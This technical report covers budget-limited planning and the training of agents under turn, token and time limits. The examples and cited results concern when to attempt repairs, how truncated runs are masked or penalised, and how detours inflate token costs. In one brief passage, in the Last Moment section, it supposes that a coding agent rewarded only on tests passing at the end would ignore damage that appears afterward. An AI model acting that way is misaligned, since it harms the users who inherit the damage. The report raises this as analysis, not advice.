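Without a cost limit, an agent maximising its chance of success can always choose its actions based on the current state alone. With a limit, it may also need to consider how much it has spent. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* gives an example that shows why, and this report applies the example's numbers to a repair.

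An agent has a budget of 5 units. It first diagnoses a fault, which uses either 1 or 3 units with equal probability, and then chooses between two repairs. The slow repair always uses 3 units. The quick one uses 1 unit half the time, but otherwise it goes wrong and uses 6 units before it works.

| Budget left after the diagnosis | Chance with the slow repair | Chance with the quick repair |
|---|---|---|
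| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 to 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 or more | 100% | 100% |

If the diagnosis uses 1 unit, the agent has 4 left and should choose the slow repair, which is certain to fit. If the diagnosis uses 3 units, the 2 left are too few for the slow repair, so the agent should try the quick one, which has a 50% chance of success. This policy succeeds with a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Always choosing the same repair, whether slow or quick, succeeds only half the time.

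A planner that minimises average budget use would always choose the slow repair, which uses 3 units on average compared with 3.5 for the quick one, even when the slow repair can't finish within the remaining budget. The agent also needs to know how much budget it has left. If the harness doesn't show how much the diagnosis used, the agent can't tell the two cases apart, and its best chance of success falls from 75% to 50%.

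### How hard it is to compute the exact chance

If the outcome of every action is certain and the planner has a list of the states, it is easy to check whether a goal is reachable within a budget. For example, a shortest-path algorithm can check whether a traveller can get from Copenhagen to Kyoto in under 15 hours. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* studies the case where outcomes are uncertain. Its *cost problem* is to decide whether some policy can satisfy a condition on the total cost with at least a given probability. The paper assumes that costs are non-negative whole numbers written in binary, that probabilities are fractions of such numbers, and that every policy eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

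A problem with dead ends can still meet the last condition if the planner models each dead end as a state that leads to the target at a cost above the budget. One of the paper's proofs does this.

The difficulty depends on whether the agent has choices and whether it can return to an earlier state:

| | No return to an earlier state | Return possible |
|---|---|---|
| No choices | PP-complete | PosSLP-hard, in PSPACE |
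| Choices | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, and EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. PSPACE includes PP, the class from the previous section. "Complete" means that a problem belongs to a class and is as hard as any other in it, so an EXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications starting from 0 and 1 ends in a positive number. It is difficult because the numbers can become too long to write out. For processes without choices, *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (2016) later lowered the upper bound from PSPACE to the counting hierarchy, a family of classes within PSPACE that builds on PP.

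Recoverability needs only the simplest condition, that the total cost is at most B. The hardness results in the left column of the table hold even for this condition. The EXP-hardness proof does not cover it, because that proof uses a condition that the total must equal an exact value. The paper leaves open whether the problem is easier with a single upper limit.

*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) studies the closely related problem of deciding whether a given action is the best first action for reaching a goal within H steps. This problem is EXP-complete if H is written in binary, so even a planner with a perfect model may need exponential time to choose the agent's next action. The paper leaves open the complexity of deciding whether some policy can achieve a given expected reward within H steps.

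These results are less discouraging for agents than they may sound, because value iteration runs in polynomial time when the limit is small compared with the size of the model, as with 100 steps. "Exponential" here means exponential in the length of the input. A budget of two million tokens is only 21 binary digits long, and each further digit doubles the number of budget levels the planner has to consider.

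A planner can simplify a token budget by rounding each action's token use up to the next thousand, so that a budget of two million tokens has 2,000 levels instead of two million. A policy that stays within the rounded budget also stays within the real one, so the computed chance of success is never too high. If the planner rounds down instead, the computed chance is never too low. In a run of 100 actions, rounding up adds fewer than 100,000 tokens, or 5% of the budget, so the two estimates will often be close. They can still differ a lot if an important repair barely fits within the budget.

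The two extreme cases, where success is impossible or certain, are easier still. To find out whether any chance of success remains, a planner can assume that every action has its luckiest result and look for the path that uses the least budget. Balaji and colleagues note that checking whether the agent can reach the goal within H steps with certainty takes polynomial time. A planner can therefore identify lost and safe positions quickly, and it needs the slower calculation only to find the exact chance in between. For a real agent, though, not having a model of what its actions will do is a bigger obstacle than the complexity of the budget problem.

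The theory also bears on how large to set a limit. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* gives a formula for a budget that is large enough to succeed with probability τ whatever the policy does, provided that every policy reaches the target eventually:

B = k · ⌈ n · ( −ln(1 − τ) / pⁿ + 1 ) ⌉,

where k is the largest cost of one action, n is the number of states, p is the smallest non-zero probability in the model and the brackets mean rounding up. For the four-step repair that works 30% of the time, there are two states (broken and fixed). A 90% chance of success gives B = 216. In fact 28 steps are enough, since seven attempts succeed with a probability of 92%. The formula is too generous to use as a limit, but it gives a search somewhere to start. The planner can try half that budget, check whether it is still enough, and keep narrowing the range until it finds the smallest budget that works.

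### Budgets that an agent can refill

A budget of steps or money only shrinks during a run, but a drone can recharge its battery. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) models rechargeable resources with *consumption Markov decision processes*. The agent has a store of the resource with a fixed capacity, and each action uses a certain amount. At certain states, called reload states, the store refills completely and instantly. The agent fails if an action needs more than the store holds.

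In a model with reload states, where the budget can be refilled, an agent with too little left to reach the goal may still recover if it can get to a reload state first. But if both the goal and every other reload state are more than a full budget away from there, refilling only delays the failure.

The algorithm of Blahoudek and colleagues takes this into account. For each state, it computes the smallest amount of the resource that guarantees reaching a reload state, even in the worst case. Each action requires what it uses plus the largest amount required by any of its possible next states, and the agent picks the action with the lowest total. The algorithm then removes every reload state from which a full store doesn't guarantee reaching the next one. It repeats the process with those that remain, because removing one reload state can leave others without one in reach. In one of the paper's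 examples, one of four reload states is removed first, and two of the other three are removed later because they depend on it.

In another example, the agent has a capacity of 20 units. An attempt at the target uses 5 units and succeeds half the time. After a failure, the agent needs 5 more units to get to a reload state, so it should attempt the target only when it has at least 10 units, and go to reload otherwise. The choice has to depend on how many units remain, because an agent that always attempts the target risks running out and one that always reloads never reaches it.

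When the agent comes back from refilling, it has 19 units. A failed attempt uses 8, including the way back, so the agent can make two attempts before it has to refill again. Since it can repeat this as often as necessary, it reaches the target with probability 1. If the budget couldn't be refilled, the agent could make only a limited number of attempts and would always have some chance of failing.

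The algorithms for finding such policies run in polynomial time, even though the plain cost problem is hard. One reason is that they look only for policies that succeed with probability 1 or with some positive probability, and don't compute the exact probability. Another is that a refill is instant and complete. In older "energy" models, each action can add or remove any amount, and nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for these as of 2021.

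Of a language-model agent's budgets, the context window is most like a battery, which compaction recharges. The comparison is imperfect because the summary takes up part of the window, and writing it uses tokens and money. A run may therefore have enough room in the window after every compaction and still exceed its token budget.

*Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026) divides a run into fragments that end at reload states and requires each fragment to fit within the resource capacity. By the same reasoning, an agent with a 200,000-token window can work through 500,000 tokens of material if it compacts along the way, but it can't read a 250,000-token output in one call. The paper also allows for actions whose probabilities are unknown. Among policies that never exhaust the resource, whatever the environment does, its planner looks for one that maximises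 the probability of completing the task.

An agent that can't observe the full state can still keep track of its resource. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (2022) models such an agent by adding an intermediate state after each action, where the agent observes how much of the resource the action used. This gives the agent no new information, because the model assumes that the agent can always calculate its exact consumption. A language-model agent often can't calculate its consumption of tokens or money unless the harness reports it.

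## What do finite horizons and time limits change in reinforcement learning?

The planning methods above need a model of what each action does. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without one and learns from rewards over many training runs. The training software usually cuts a run off after a fixed number of steps and starts a new one. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the limit is part of the task, and nothing after the last step counts. In the second, the task has no deadline, and the limit exists only because many short runs give the agent more varied experience than one long run.

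A repair that doesn't finish before the time limit is worthless if the limit is part of the task, but it may still be a good repair if the training software merely interrupted it.

### The learning target in each case

Many algorithms estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. After each step, *temporal-difference learning* moves the estimate for the old state towards a target, usually the reward just received plus the current estimate for the new state. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. The two cases use different targets for the step at which the time limit ends the run.

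Let r be the reward, s′ the new state, b the number of steps left before the action, and γ a discount factor of at most 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the limit is part of the task, the target is

- r, if the run ends for any reason
- r + γ · v(s′, b − 1), otherwise.

If the limit only makes training convenient, the target is

- r, if the environment itself ends the run
- r + γ · v(s′), otherwise, including when the limit cuts the run off.

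In the first case, the value depends on the remaining steps as well as the state. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and γ is 1, the highest achievable v(s, b) is the probability P(s, b) defined earlier. Pardo and colleagues call an agent that receives b as an input *time-aware*. To an agent without this input, the time limit looks like a random event that can end the run in any state. How often a run ends in a given state depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent spends all T steps in its starting state, the run ends there once in T steps, but if it always leaves at once, the run never ends there. The agent's value estimate for a state therefore averages over different amounts of time left, and this average shifts as the agent learns.

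If the limit is always the same, the number of steps already taken works as well as the number left. A language model that sees its whole history could count the steps taken. But the count is harder to recover after a compaction, and it is misleading if the limit in use differs from the one in training.

Pardo and colleagues call their rule for the second case *partial-episode bootstrapping*. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which could hop for at least a million steps after training on runs of only 200. A time-aware agent trained on the same robot with a real limit of 300 steps learned to throw itself forward just before the end, because the fall no longer mattered. This is the best behaviour if the run really ends at step 300, but a bad one if it continues.

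### Three examples of decisions near a deadline

The Last Moment problem has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives −1. If the agent jumps with n steps left, its total reward is 1 − (n − 1) = 2 − n. In a run of ten steps, jumping at once gives −8, jumping with two steps left gives 0, and jumping on the last step gives 1. A time-aware agent can learn to wait nine steps and then jump. If the limit is three steps or more, an agent that can't tell the steps apart does best by never jumping.

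The jump is irreversible at every step, but it does less harm the later it happens, because less of the damage falls within the run. A repairable mistake instead becomes more dangerous as the steps run out. The example also shows a risk of training with a hard limit. If a coding agent's reward depends only on whether the tests pass at the end, the agent has no reason to avoid damage that appears afterward.

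**The Two-Goal Gridworld** has a goal with a reward of 50 in one corner and a goal with a reward of 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and staying put carries none. The agent starts in a random cell, and the run ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. The best policy is to walk to a goal if the agent can reach one in time, and otherwise to stay put.

An agent that doesn't see the remaining time learns something else. Its value for a cell next to the larger goal is correct, at 50 − 1 = 49. From a cell farther away, a move is the last of the run about a third of the time, so the target includes the value of the next cell only two times out of three. With γ = 0.99, the value becomes

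v(s) = ⅔ · (−1 + 0.99 · v(s′)) + ⅓ · (−1) = −1 + 0.66 · v(s′),

where s′ is the best neighbouring cell. Applying this formula cell by cell, and ignoring the smaller goal, gives the following values:

| Distance from the larger goal | Value learned without the time | Correct value with three steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31 | 48 |
| 3 | 20 | 46 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |

The agent has learned to assign positive value to effective dead ends, which are cells from which it can't reach the goal in time. When it is four cells from the goal with three steps left, its slack is −1, but it estimates a reward of 12. It walks towards the goal, runs out of steps and ends with −3, when it could have had 0 by staying put.

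Pardo and colleagues point out that the leak comes from bootstrapping. Methods that learn only from the total reward of complete runs avoid this, though they still can't solve Last Moment without observing the remaining time. If the three-step limit is only a training convenience, the agent should bootstrap at the cutoff too. It then learns to walk to the larger goal from everywhere, which is the best policy for a task without a deadline.

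**Queue of Cars** puts the agent in a slow queue, nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the run. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

Without a limit, the agent should never overtake, since the queue gets it to the exit eventually, after 18 steps on average. If it always overtook, it would crash before the exit about 65% of the time. With only nine steps, every one of them has to move the car forward. Overtaking nine times then succeeds with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%, and staying in the queue succeeds with probability 0.5⁹, or 0.2%. Close to the exit, the recursion for P gives these chances of success, if the agent makes the best choices after the next step:

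| Places to the exit | Steps left | Stay in the queue now | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 64% |
| 2 | 3 | 77% | 78% |
| 2 | 4 | 87% | 84% |

When the agent is two places from its goal with four steps left, it should stay in the queue. If the queue doesn't move on the next step, the agent has three steps left and should overtake. The delay made overtaking the right choice despite the danger, even though nothing on the road had changed. In the experiments, a time-aware agent learned to make this switch. Agents that couldn't see the remaining time learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous actions for each position, and the mixture varied with the random seed.

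A time limit also makes it harder to judge an agent's last steps from its trajectory. A coding agent that submits an untested patch with one step left may be taking the best action still available after an earlier delay.

### When every mistake is reversible but some take too long

Reinforcement-learning theory often assumes that a Markov decision process is *communicating*, which means that from any state some policy leads to any other. Such a process has no dead ends if the goal is one of its states. Its *diameter* measures how slow the slowest journey is. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) bases the definition on the number of steps T(s′ | π, s) that policy π takes to get from s to s′ for the first time:

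D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of min over policies π of E[ T(s′ | π, s) ].

For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the largest of these minimum averages.

A web catalogue might have 50 pages and only a "next" button, which leads from the last page back to the first. An agent that clicks once too often has to click 49 more times to get back, so the diameter is 49. The agent can still get back if it has 60 clicks left, but not if it has 30, even though nothing in the catalogue is irreversible.

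When the results of actions are certain, the goal is never more than D steps away, where D is the diameter, so effective dead ends can appear only once the remaining budget has fallen below D. When results are uncertain, the guarantee is weaker: a policy that takes at most D steps on average has at least a 50% chance of reaching the goal within 2D steps. If it fails, the agent is still at most D steps away on average, so another 2D steps at least halve the remaining risk. With a diameter of 20, 80 steps are enough for a 75% chance of reaching the goal from any state.

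The diameter can be far larger than any practical budget. In a birth and death process, the state is a number that goes up or down by one at a time, like the length of a queue. For the processes in *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*, the diameter grows at least as fast as S^(S−2), where S is the number of states. With ten states, this is 10⁸, so getting from one state to another could take on the order of a hundred million steps, even though every state is reachable.

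The paper also restates a general lower bound, in terms of the diameter D, on *regret*, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. The bound applies only to horizons of at least D · S · A steps, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. It also requires at least ten states, at least ten actions and a diameter of at least 20 log_A S. The shortest horizon it covers is therefore 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 steps, so it doesn't apply to an agent limited to 100 steps.

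The diameter describes the worst pair of states, and most agents never need to travel between them. The cost-to-go from the state that follows a particular mistake is a better measure of whether that mistake is fatal.

### Reversibility within K steps

A more practical measure asks whether the agent gets back to where it was within K steps. In Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, this is a return with an explicit deadline. When the agent takes action a in state s at step t, the algorithm stores a record of s, a and the deadline t + K. If the agent returns to s by then, the record counts as y = 1. If the deadline passes first, it counts as y = 0. The algorithm then updates its estimate of how reversible the action is:

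Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Φ(s, a) + α · y,

where α is a small learning rate. If the agent's behaviour is stable and it takes the action often enough, Φ settles around the probability of returning within K steps.

The agent receives a penalty of λ(1 − Φ) for each action, which makes actions that it rarely undoes in time less attractive. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the algorithm also restores the agent to its previous state. In CliffWalking, a small gridworld with a cliff along one edge, this method cut falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. In tests that removed parts of the method, most of the gain came from restoring the previous state. Restoring a state uses none of the slack that a repair would use, but the training software has to support it, and an agent on a live website usually can't request it.

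Whether an action counts as reversible depends on K. In the catalogue, one extra click is irreversible for K = 10 and reversible for K = 60. Sorstkins and colleagues keep K fixed and count it from the action, so Φ can be high for an action taken five steps before the end of a run, when too few steps remain to undo it. A version for a limited budget would need a separate estimate for each number of remaining steps, or at least a K no larger than that number.

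Φ also describes what the agent does rather than what it could do, so even an action that is easy to undo gets a low score if the agent never tries to undo it. A good agent also has no reason to undo many useful actions, such as submitting a finished patch, and the penalty discourages those too.

Sorstkins and colleagues set out to improve on an earlier measure by Grinsztajn, which is based on the order in which states appear in past runs. A transition is probably irreversible if one state almost always comes after the other, and probably reversible if the order is mixed. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) object in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that order can't show that an agent is stuck. Once an object has fallen off a robot's table and come to rest, all later states are identical, as they are when an object rests safely on the table.

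Their benchmark of simulated robot tasks instead labels states with a *recovery horizon*, the fewest steps in which a recovery policy returns to the task's starting conditions. To find it, the benchmark saves the simulator's state, tries recovery routines and then restores the saved state. A user can compare this number with the remaining budget, though finishing the task takes further steps. If no routine succeeds, the label is "irreversible", and 28.3% of the dataset's 44.9 million transitions have this label. Some of these labels may be wrong, since a failed search doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

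Shaik and Venkataraman also built a twin of each trap that looks the same but allows escape. In one twin, a force pulls the robot inwards at 0.8 times the robot's maximum strength, so it can still get out. Agents that had to learn without outside resets, including one using the method from *Learning to Undo*, got stuck more often as the real traps grew, but none got stuck in the twins. Agents that the software reset at the end of each episode kept learning in both. A time limit in training can therefore free an agent from its mistakes by resetting it, but the agent may not be reset in use.

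### Which case applies to language-model agents?

Deployed agents nearly always have some limit, so the first case seems to apply. But the limit in training is often lower. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a coding agent has 60 turns and a 65,536-token context window in training, but 150 turns and twice the context in evaluation. The paper says the training limit is shorter because of the cost of collecting many runs per task. Between turns 60 and 150, the limit is there only for convenience in training, and a run that it cuts off might have succeeded in deployment.

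Agents can benefit from turns beyond their training limit. *SLIC* (2026) trains small models to tune analogue circuits with four turns per run. In tests, their success rate keeps rising with up to 32 turns, though most of the gain comes early. In *TRUST-SQL* (2026), an agent that writes database queries reached its highest accuracy, 64.9%, with 10 turns in training and 15 in use. According to the paper, the extra turns let the agent recover from early mistakes in exploring the database.

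Partial-episode bootstrapping would be the natural choice for a training limit of this kind, but the most common training method for these agents, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), doesn't estimate the values of states. In GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times. Each run's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every action in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because GRPO uses the rewards of whole runs, value can't leak as in the gridworld. But GRPO also doesn't estimate how much more reward a truncated run could have earned, so designers have to either score the run as a failure or leave it out.

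Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Two runs succeed, three submit a wrong answer and three hit the limit. The advantages are as follows:

| Treatment of truncated runs | Success | Wrong answer | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Masked after computing the average | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Left out of the average as well | 1.22 | −0.82 | 0 |

*Masking* a run removes its effect on the update. *Video-o3* (2026), an agent that searches long videos for clues, uses the version in the second row. It multiplies each advantage by 1 if the run finished within its turn and context limits, and by 0 otherwise.

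### Scoring truncated runs as failures

The simplest rule gives a reward of 0 to every run that reaches the limit. This is the right rule when the limit is part of the task, and it teaches the agent that a repair it can't finish within the limit is worth no more than a wrong answer.

An agent trained with a limit of 60 turns can learn habits that hurt it when the limit in use is 150. Suppose it notices at turn 50 that it has edited the wrong file, and the repair takes 15 turns. In training, the repair always runs past the limit and earns 0, and training makes its steps less likely, even the sensible ones. Submitting a guess that is right 10% of the time earns 0.1 on average, so the agent learns to guess, even though in use it could finish the repair with 85 turns to spare. If it can't see how many turns are left, it may also learn to avoid long repairs early in a run, when they would fit.

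*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that grows with the length of a run. In the first training stage, runs are limited to 40 turns and lose 1/30 of a point for each turn after the tenth. A successful run of 40 turns therefore scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a run that fails within ten turns. Under this rule, a repair that takes n more turns is worth trying only if it raises the chance of success by more than n/30, which is 50 percentage points for a repair of 15 turns. In the second stage, the limit is 80 turns and each turn after the tenth loses 1/70 of a point, so the same repair needs to add only about 21 points. The penalty works like the penalty for failure in planning theory, except that it applies to time. It discourages some repairs that would have fitted within the limit.

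### Masking truncated runs

Masking avoids punishing an agent for a repair that the limit interrupted. In the example of the wrong file, the truncated repair now has an advantage of 0, while the guess has an average advantage of 0.1 × 1.73 − 0.9 × 0.58, or about −0.35. Training therefore discourages guessing and neither rewards nor punishes the repair. But masking also removes the penalty for every other way of running out of turns, including repeating the same steps, so an agent with no chance of success isn't punished for continuing until the limit.

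Golubev and colleagues warn that leaving overlong trajectories out of training can make loops more frequent, though they give no figures for this. In their runs, these trajectories often came from an agent stuck in a loop, so leaving them out removes examples from which the agent could learn to stop.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), another coding agent, masks runs that reach the maximum context, the maximum number of steps or a time limit. In its developers' comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse of the reward during training. Their explanation is that an agent sometimes writes a correct patch without knowing it, then edits unrelated files until it runs out of steps. Without masking, the whole run, including the pointless edits, earns a reward if the tests still pass. Masking limits rewards to runs in which the agent submits.

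The two accounts are compatible because they concern different truncated runs. Masking removes undeserved rewards as well as deserved punishments. Giving every unsubmitted run a 0 would solve both problems, but it would again punish sound repairs that needed more time.

A mask can also remove too many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, describes a run in which many good attempts regularly hit the cap on output length. Masking them left too few attempts per group to compare, and the model stopped improving without any visible error. Raising the cap solved the problem.

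Results from models that write a single long answer suggest that whether to mask truncated answers depends on how tight the limit is. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that roughly 40% of answers were truncated at the start of training with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking helped at a cap of this size and hurt at 32,000 tokens. A likely reason is that a tight cap cuts off many sound answers, while most answers that exceed a generous cap have gone wrong. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tries to separate sound answers from failed ones by masking a truncated answer only if it isn't already incorrect and doesn't repeat itself. Training was more stable and final performance was higher than with masking all truncated answers or none. For agents, a similar rule could mask interrupted repairs and still penalize loops,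 if the training software can recognize a loop.

*AdaTurn* (2026) avoids truncation by requiring its agent, which inspects images over several turns, to answer on the last turn. Training rewards the whole run according to whether that answer is right. With only four turns, every version of the agent beat Mini-o3, an earlier agent whose training masks runs that exceed the turn limit. This approach treats the limit as part of the task. The agent learns to give the best answer it can when too few turns remain for a repair, much as the driver in Queue of Cars learns to overtake.

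### Lengthening the limit during training

A higher step limit in training lets more repairs finish, but starting with a high one often works badly. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained web agents only on successful runs, so failed and truncated runs had no effect. The agent therefore learned only from repairs in runs that succeeded within the limit. Most tasks in their first experiment take about six steps. For these tasks, a successful run can contain at most about four steps of mistakes and repairs with a limit of ten, and about 24 with a limit of 30.

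An agent with a fixed limit of five steps learned fast, then got worse, and often stopped too early in tests that allowed more steps. With a limit of 20, learning was slow. Successful runs now contained a lot of aimless clicking, and at first the agent learned to imitate it. The paper's method, TTI, starts with a limit of ten and raises it to 30. Both benchmarks below consist of web tasks:

| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
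|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a fixed limit of 30 steps was worse than no training. TTI's growing limit helped, and the agent's use of the "back" button and new searches suggests why. Both became steadily rarer with a fixed limit of ten steps but increased under TTI once the limit reached 30. Early in training, an agent looking for a recipe kept returning to the first one it had found. Later, it went back to the list and tried others. It also picked up a bad habit, possible only with a generous limit, of starting over from the search engine after an error it could have fixed on the site.

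Other projects raise the limit in similar ways. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) increases the number of turns in phases, so that the agent masters simple tasks before it explores. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains a research agent with a limit that grows to 75 tool calls. With a fixed limit of 75, the agent's validation results got worse as training continued, even though the training loss kept falling. In *TRUST-SQL*, raising the training limit from 8 turns to 10 helped, but with a limit of 12 the agent began to use many more turns and its accuracy dropped sharply.

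Golubev and colleagues saw a smaller and less certain gain when they doubled the limit from 40 turns to 80. Their agent's score rose from 35.7% to 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified but stayed about the same on two sets of newer tasks. They also changed the context window, the choice of problems and several training settings, so the gain may not come from the extra turns.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, argue that the limit should also be able to shrink. They scored truncated runs as 0 and trained separate agents with fixed limits from 10 to 80 steps. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, success rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30, and limits up to 60 gave no further improvement. Their controller sets a target ten steps above the length that 90% of recent successful runs stay within. After each update, it moves the limit a tenth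 of the way towards the target. They compared it with fixed limits and with versions of the two growing schedules on AppWorld and on BFCL, a test of calling software functions:

| Training limit | AppWorld, 7B model | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL, 7B model | BFCL, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Schedule from *Thinking vs. Doing* | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
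| Schedule from *AgentGym-RL* | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

The controller measures only successful runs, so it can keep the limit too short for long repairs. Suppose 90% of an agent's successes take at most 15 steps, and its hardest tasks need a repair that brings the total to 40. The limit settles near 25, so every attempt at the repair scores 0, and the controller never records a success that would raise the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a single limit for all tasks may be too short for the hard ones.

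A long training horizon can also make an agent too persistent, so that it keeps making repairs that aren't worth the turns. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained with horizons from 4K to 16K. The agents with the longest horizon were the best at tasks that required recovery, where those with the shortest gave up too early, but they did worse on some easy tasks. On one task with a text editor, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 turns on average, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and took 23. On another, the 16K agent often had a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then corrected it over and over or broke the script.

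## How do mistakes use up steps, tokens, context, money and time?

The examples so far have mostly counted the steps a mistake uses up. But a single step can add 200 tokens to an agent's history or 200,000, take a second or an hour, and cost a fraction of a cent or as much as a plane ticket. A mistake that hardly matters under a step limit can therefore be impossible to recover from under a limit on tokens, money or time.

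### The parts of the cost

A mistake can use up a budget in five ways:

- The *wasted action* is the mistake itself.
- The *delay* is the useless work the agent does before it notices the mistake.
- The *diagnosis* is the work of finding out what went wrong.
- The *undoing* removes the damage.
- The *redoing* replaces correct work that the mistake or its undoing destroyed.

In the date-parsing example, the agent starts editing the wrong file at step 5 and runs the tests at step 14. The wasted action takes one step, the delay eight, the diagnosis (the test run) one and the undoing one, for a total of 11. The agent loses no correct work, so it has nothing to redo. The total excludes editing the right file, because the agent would have had to do that anyway. Slack also falls by 11 steps. Before step 5, the agent had 16 steps left and needed six, so its slack was 10. After step 14, it had six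 left and needed seven, so its slack was −1.

Most of the waste here comes from the delay in catching the mistake. If the agent had run the tests right after its first wrong edit, the mistake would have used up only three steps. A long delay does less harm when the work done in the meantime is still usable. In the website run described at the start, GPT-5 worked in the wrong directory for about 20 steps before the first sign of the mistake. If one command can move the pages to the right place, most of the work from those steps can be kept.

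Each part draws on the budgets in its own way:

| | Steps | Tokens | Context window | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted action | 1 | history sent once more | command and result | model fee, any purchase | thinking, running the command |
| Delay | 1 per action | history sent for every action | every result | fees, services left running | thinking, running, waiting |
| Diagnosis | 0 if the agent only thinks | reasoning, logs | logs | fees | thinking, tests |
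| Undoing | often 1 | history sent again | usually little | cancellation fees, lost deposits | restoring a backup |
| Redoing | 1 per action | as for the original work | the same results again | a second purchase | as for the original work |

Thinking uses no extra steps, however long it takes. So an agent near its step limit can still diagnose a mistake carefully if it has enough tokens and time.

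### Why a detour uses so many tokens

Many harnesses resend the whole history with every model call. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. The first call then sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the fortieth 80,000. The total input after n steps is

2,000 · (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 · n(n + 1),

which comes to 1.64 million tokens for 40 steps. If the agent now makes a ten-step detour, those ten calls send between 82,000 and 100,000 tokens each, or 0.91 million in total. The detour is a quarter as long as the run before it but uses more than half as many tokens. Every later call also carries the 20,000 tokens that the detour added to the history.

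The same detour at the start would use only 110,000 tokens while it lasted. But it would add 20,000 tokens to each of the 40 calls that followed, or 800,000 in all, so the total would again be 910,000. In general, a detour of m steps in a task with n useful steps adds 1,000 · m(2n + m + 1) tokens, wherever it occurs.

The full effect of an early detour on token use becomes visible only later. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the detour prevents the agent from finishing, because the run now takes 50 steps and needs 2.55 million. Yet when the detour ends, the agent has used only 4% of its budget. Anyone who judges the damage by the tokens used so far will think the run is safe, but the agent now needs more tokens to finish because every remaining call uses more of them.

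A harness that can drop the detour from the history would let this run finish within its budget. The ten wasted steps would still use 110,000 tokens, but the 40 useful steps would use 1.64 million as before, for a total of 1.75 million.

### What prompt caching changes

Model providers can store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins with the same text. Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Folio*, which presents a system for managing an agent's history, write the cost of a run as the sum over all its calls of

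p_h · h + p_u · u + p_w · w + p_o · o,

where h is the number of input tokens read from the cache, u the number of uncached input tokens, w the number written to the cache and o the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of one such token. For the model they used, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a new input token costs 30 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 90 times as much.

In the late detour, each call could read all but its newest 2,000 input tokens from the cache. Of the 910,000 input tokens, 890,000 would then be cached and 20,000 would be new. A new token costs 30 times as much as a cached one, so the input would cost as much as 890,000 + 30 × 20,000 = 1.49 million cached tokens. Without caching, it would cost as much as 27.3 million cached tokens, or about 18 times as much. Output costs the same either way.

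But a cached token takes up as much of the context window as any other token. If the window holds 128,000 tokens and the harness reserves 8,000 for the response, the rest fits 60 steps of 2,000 tokens each. The detour takes up the space of ten of those steps, however little it cost.

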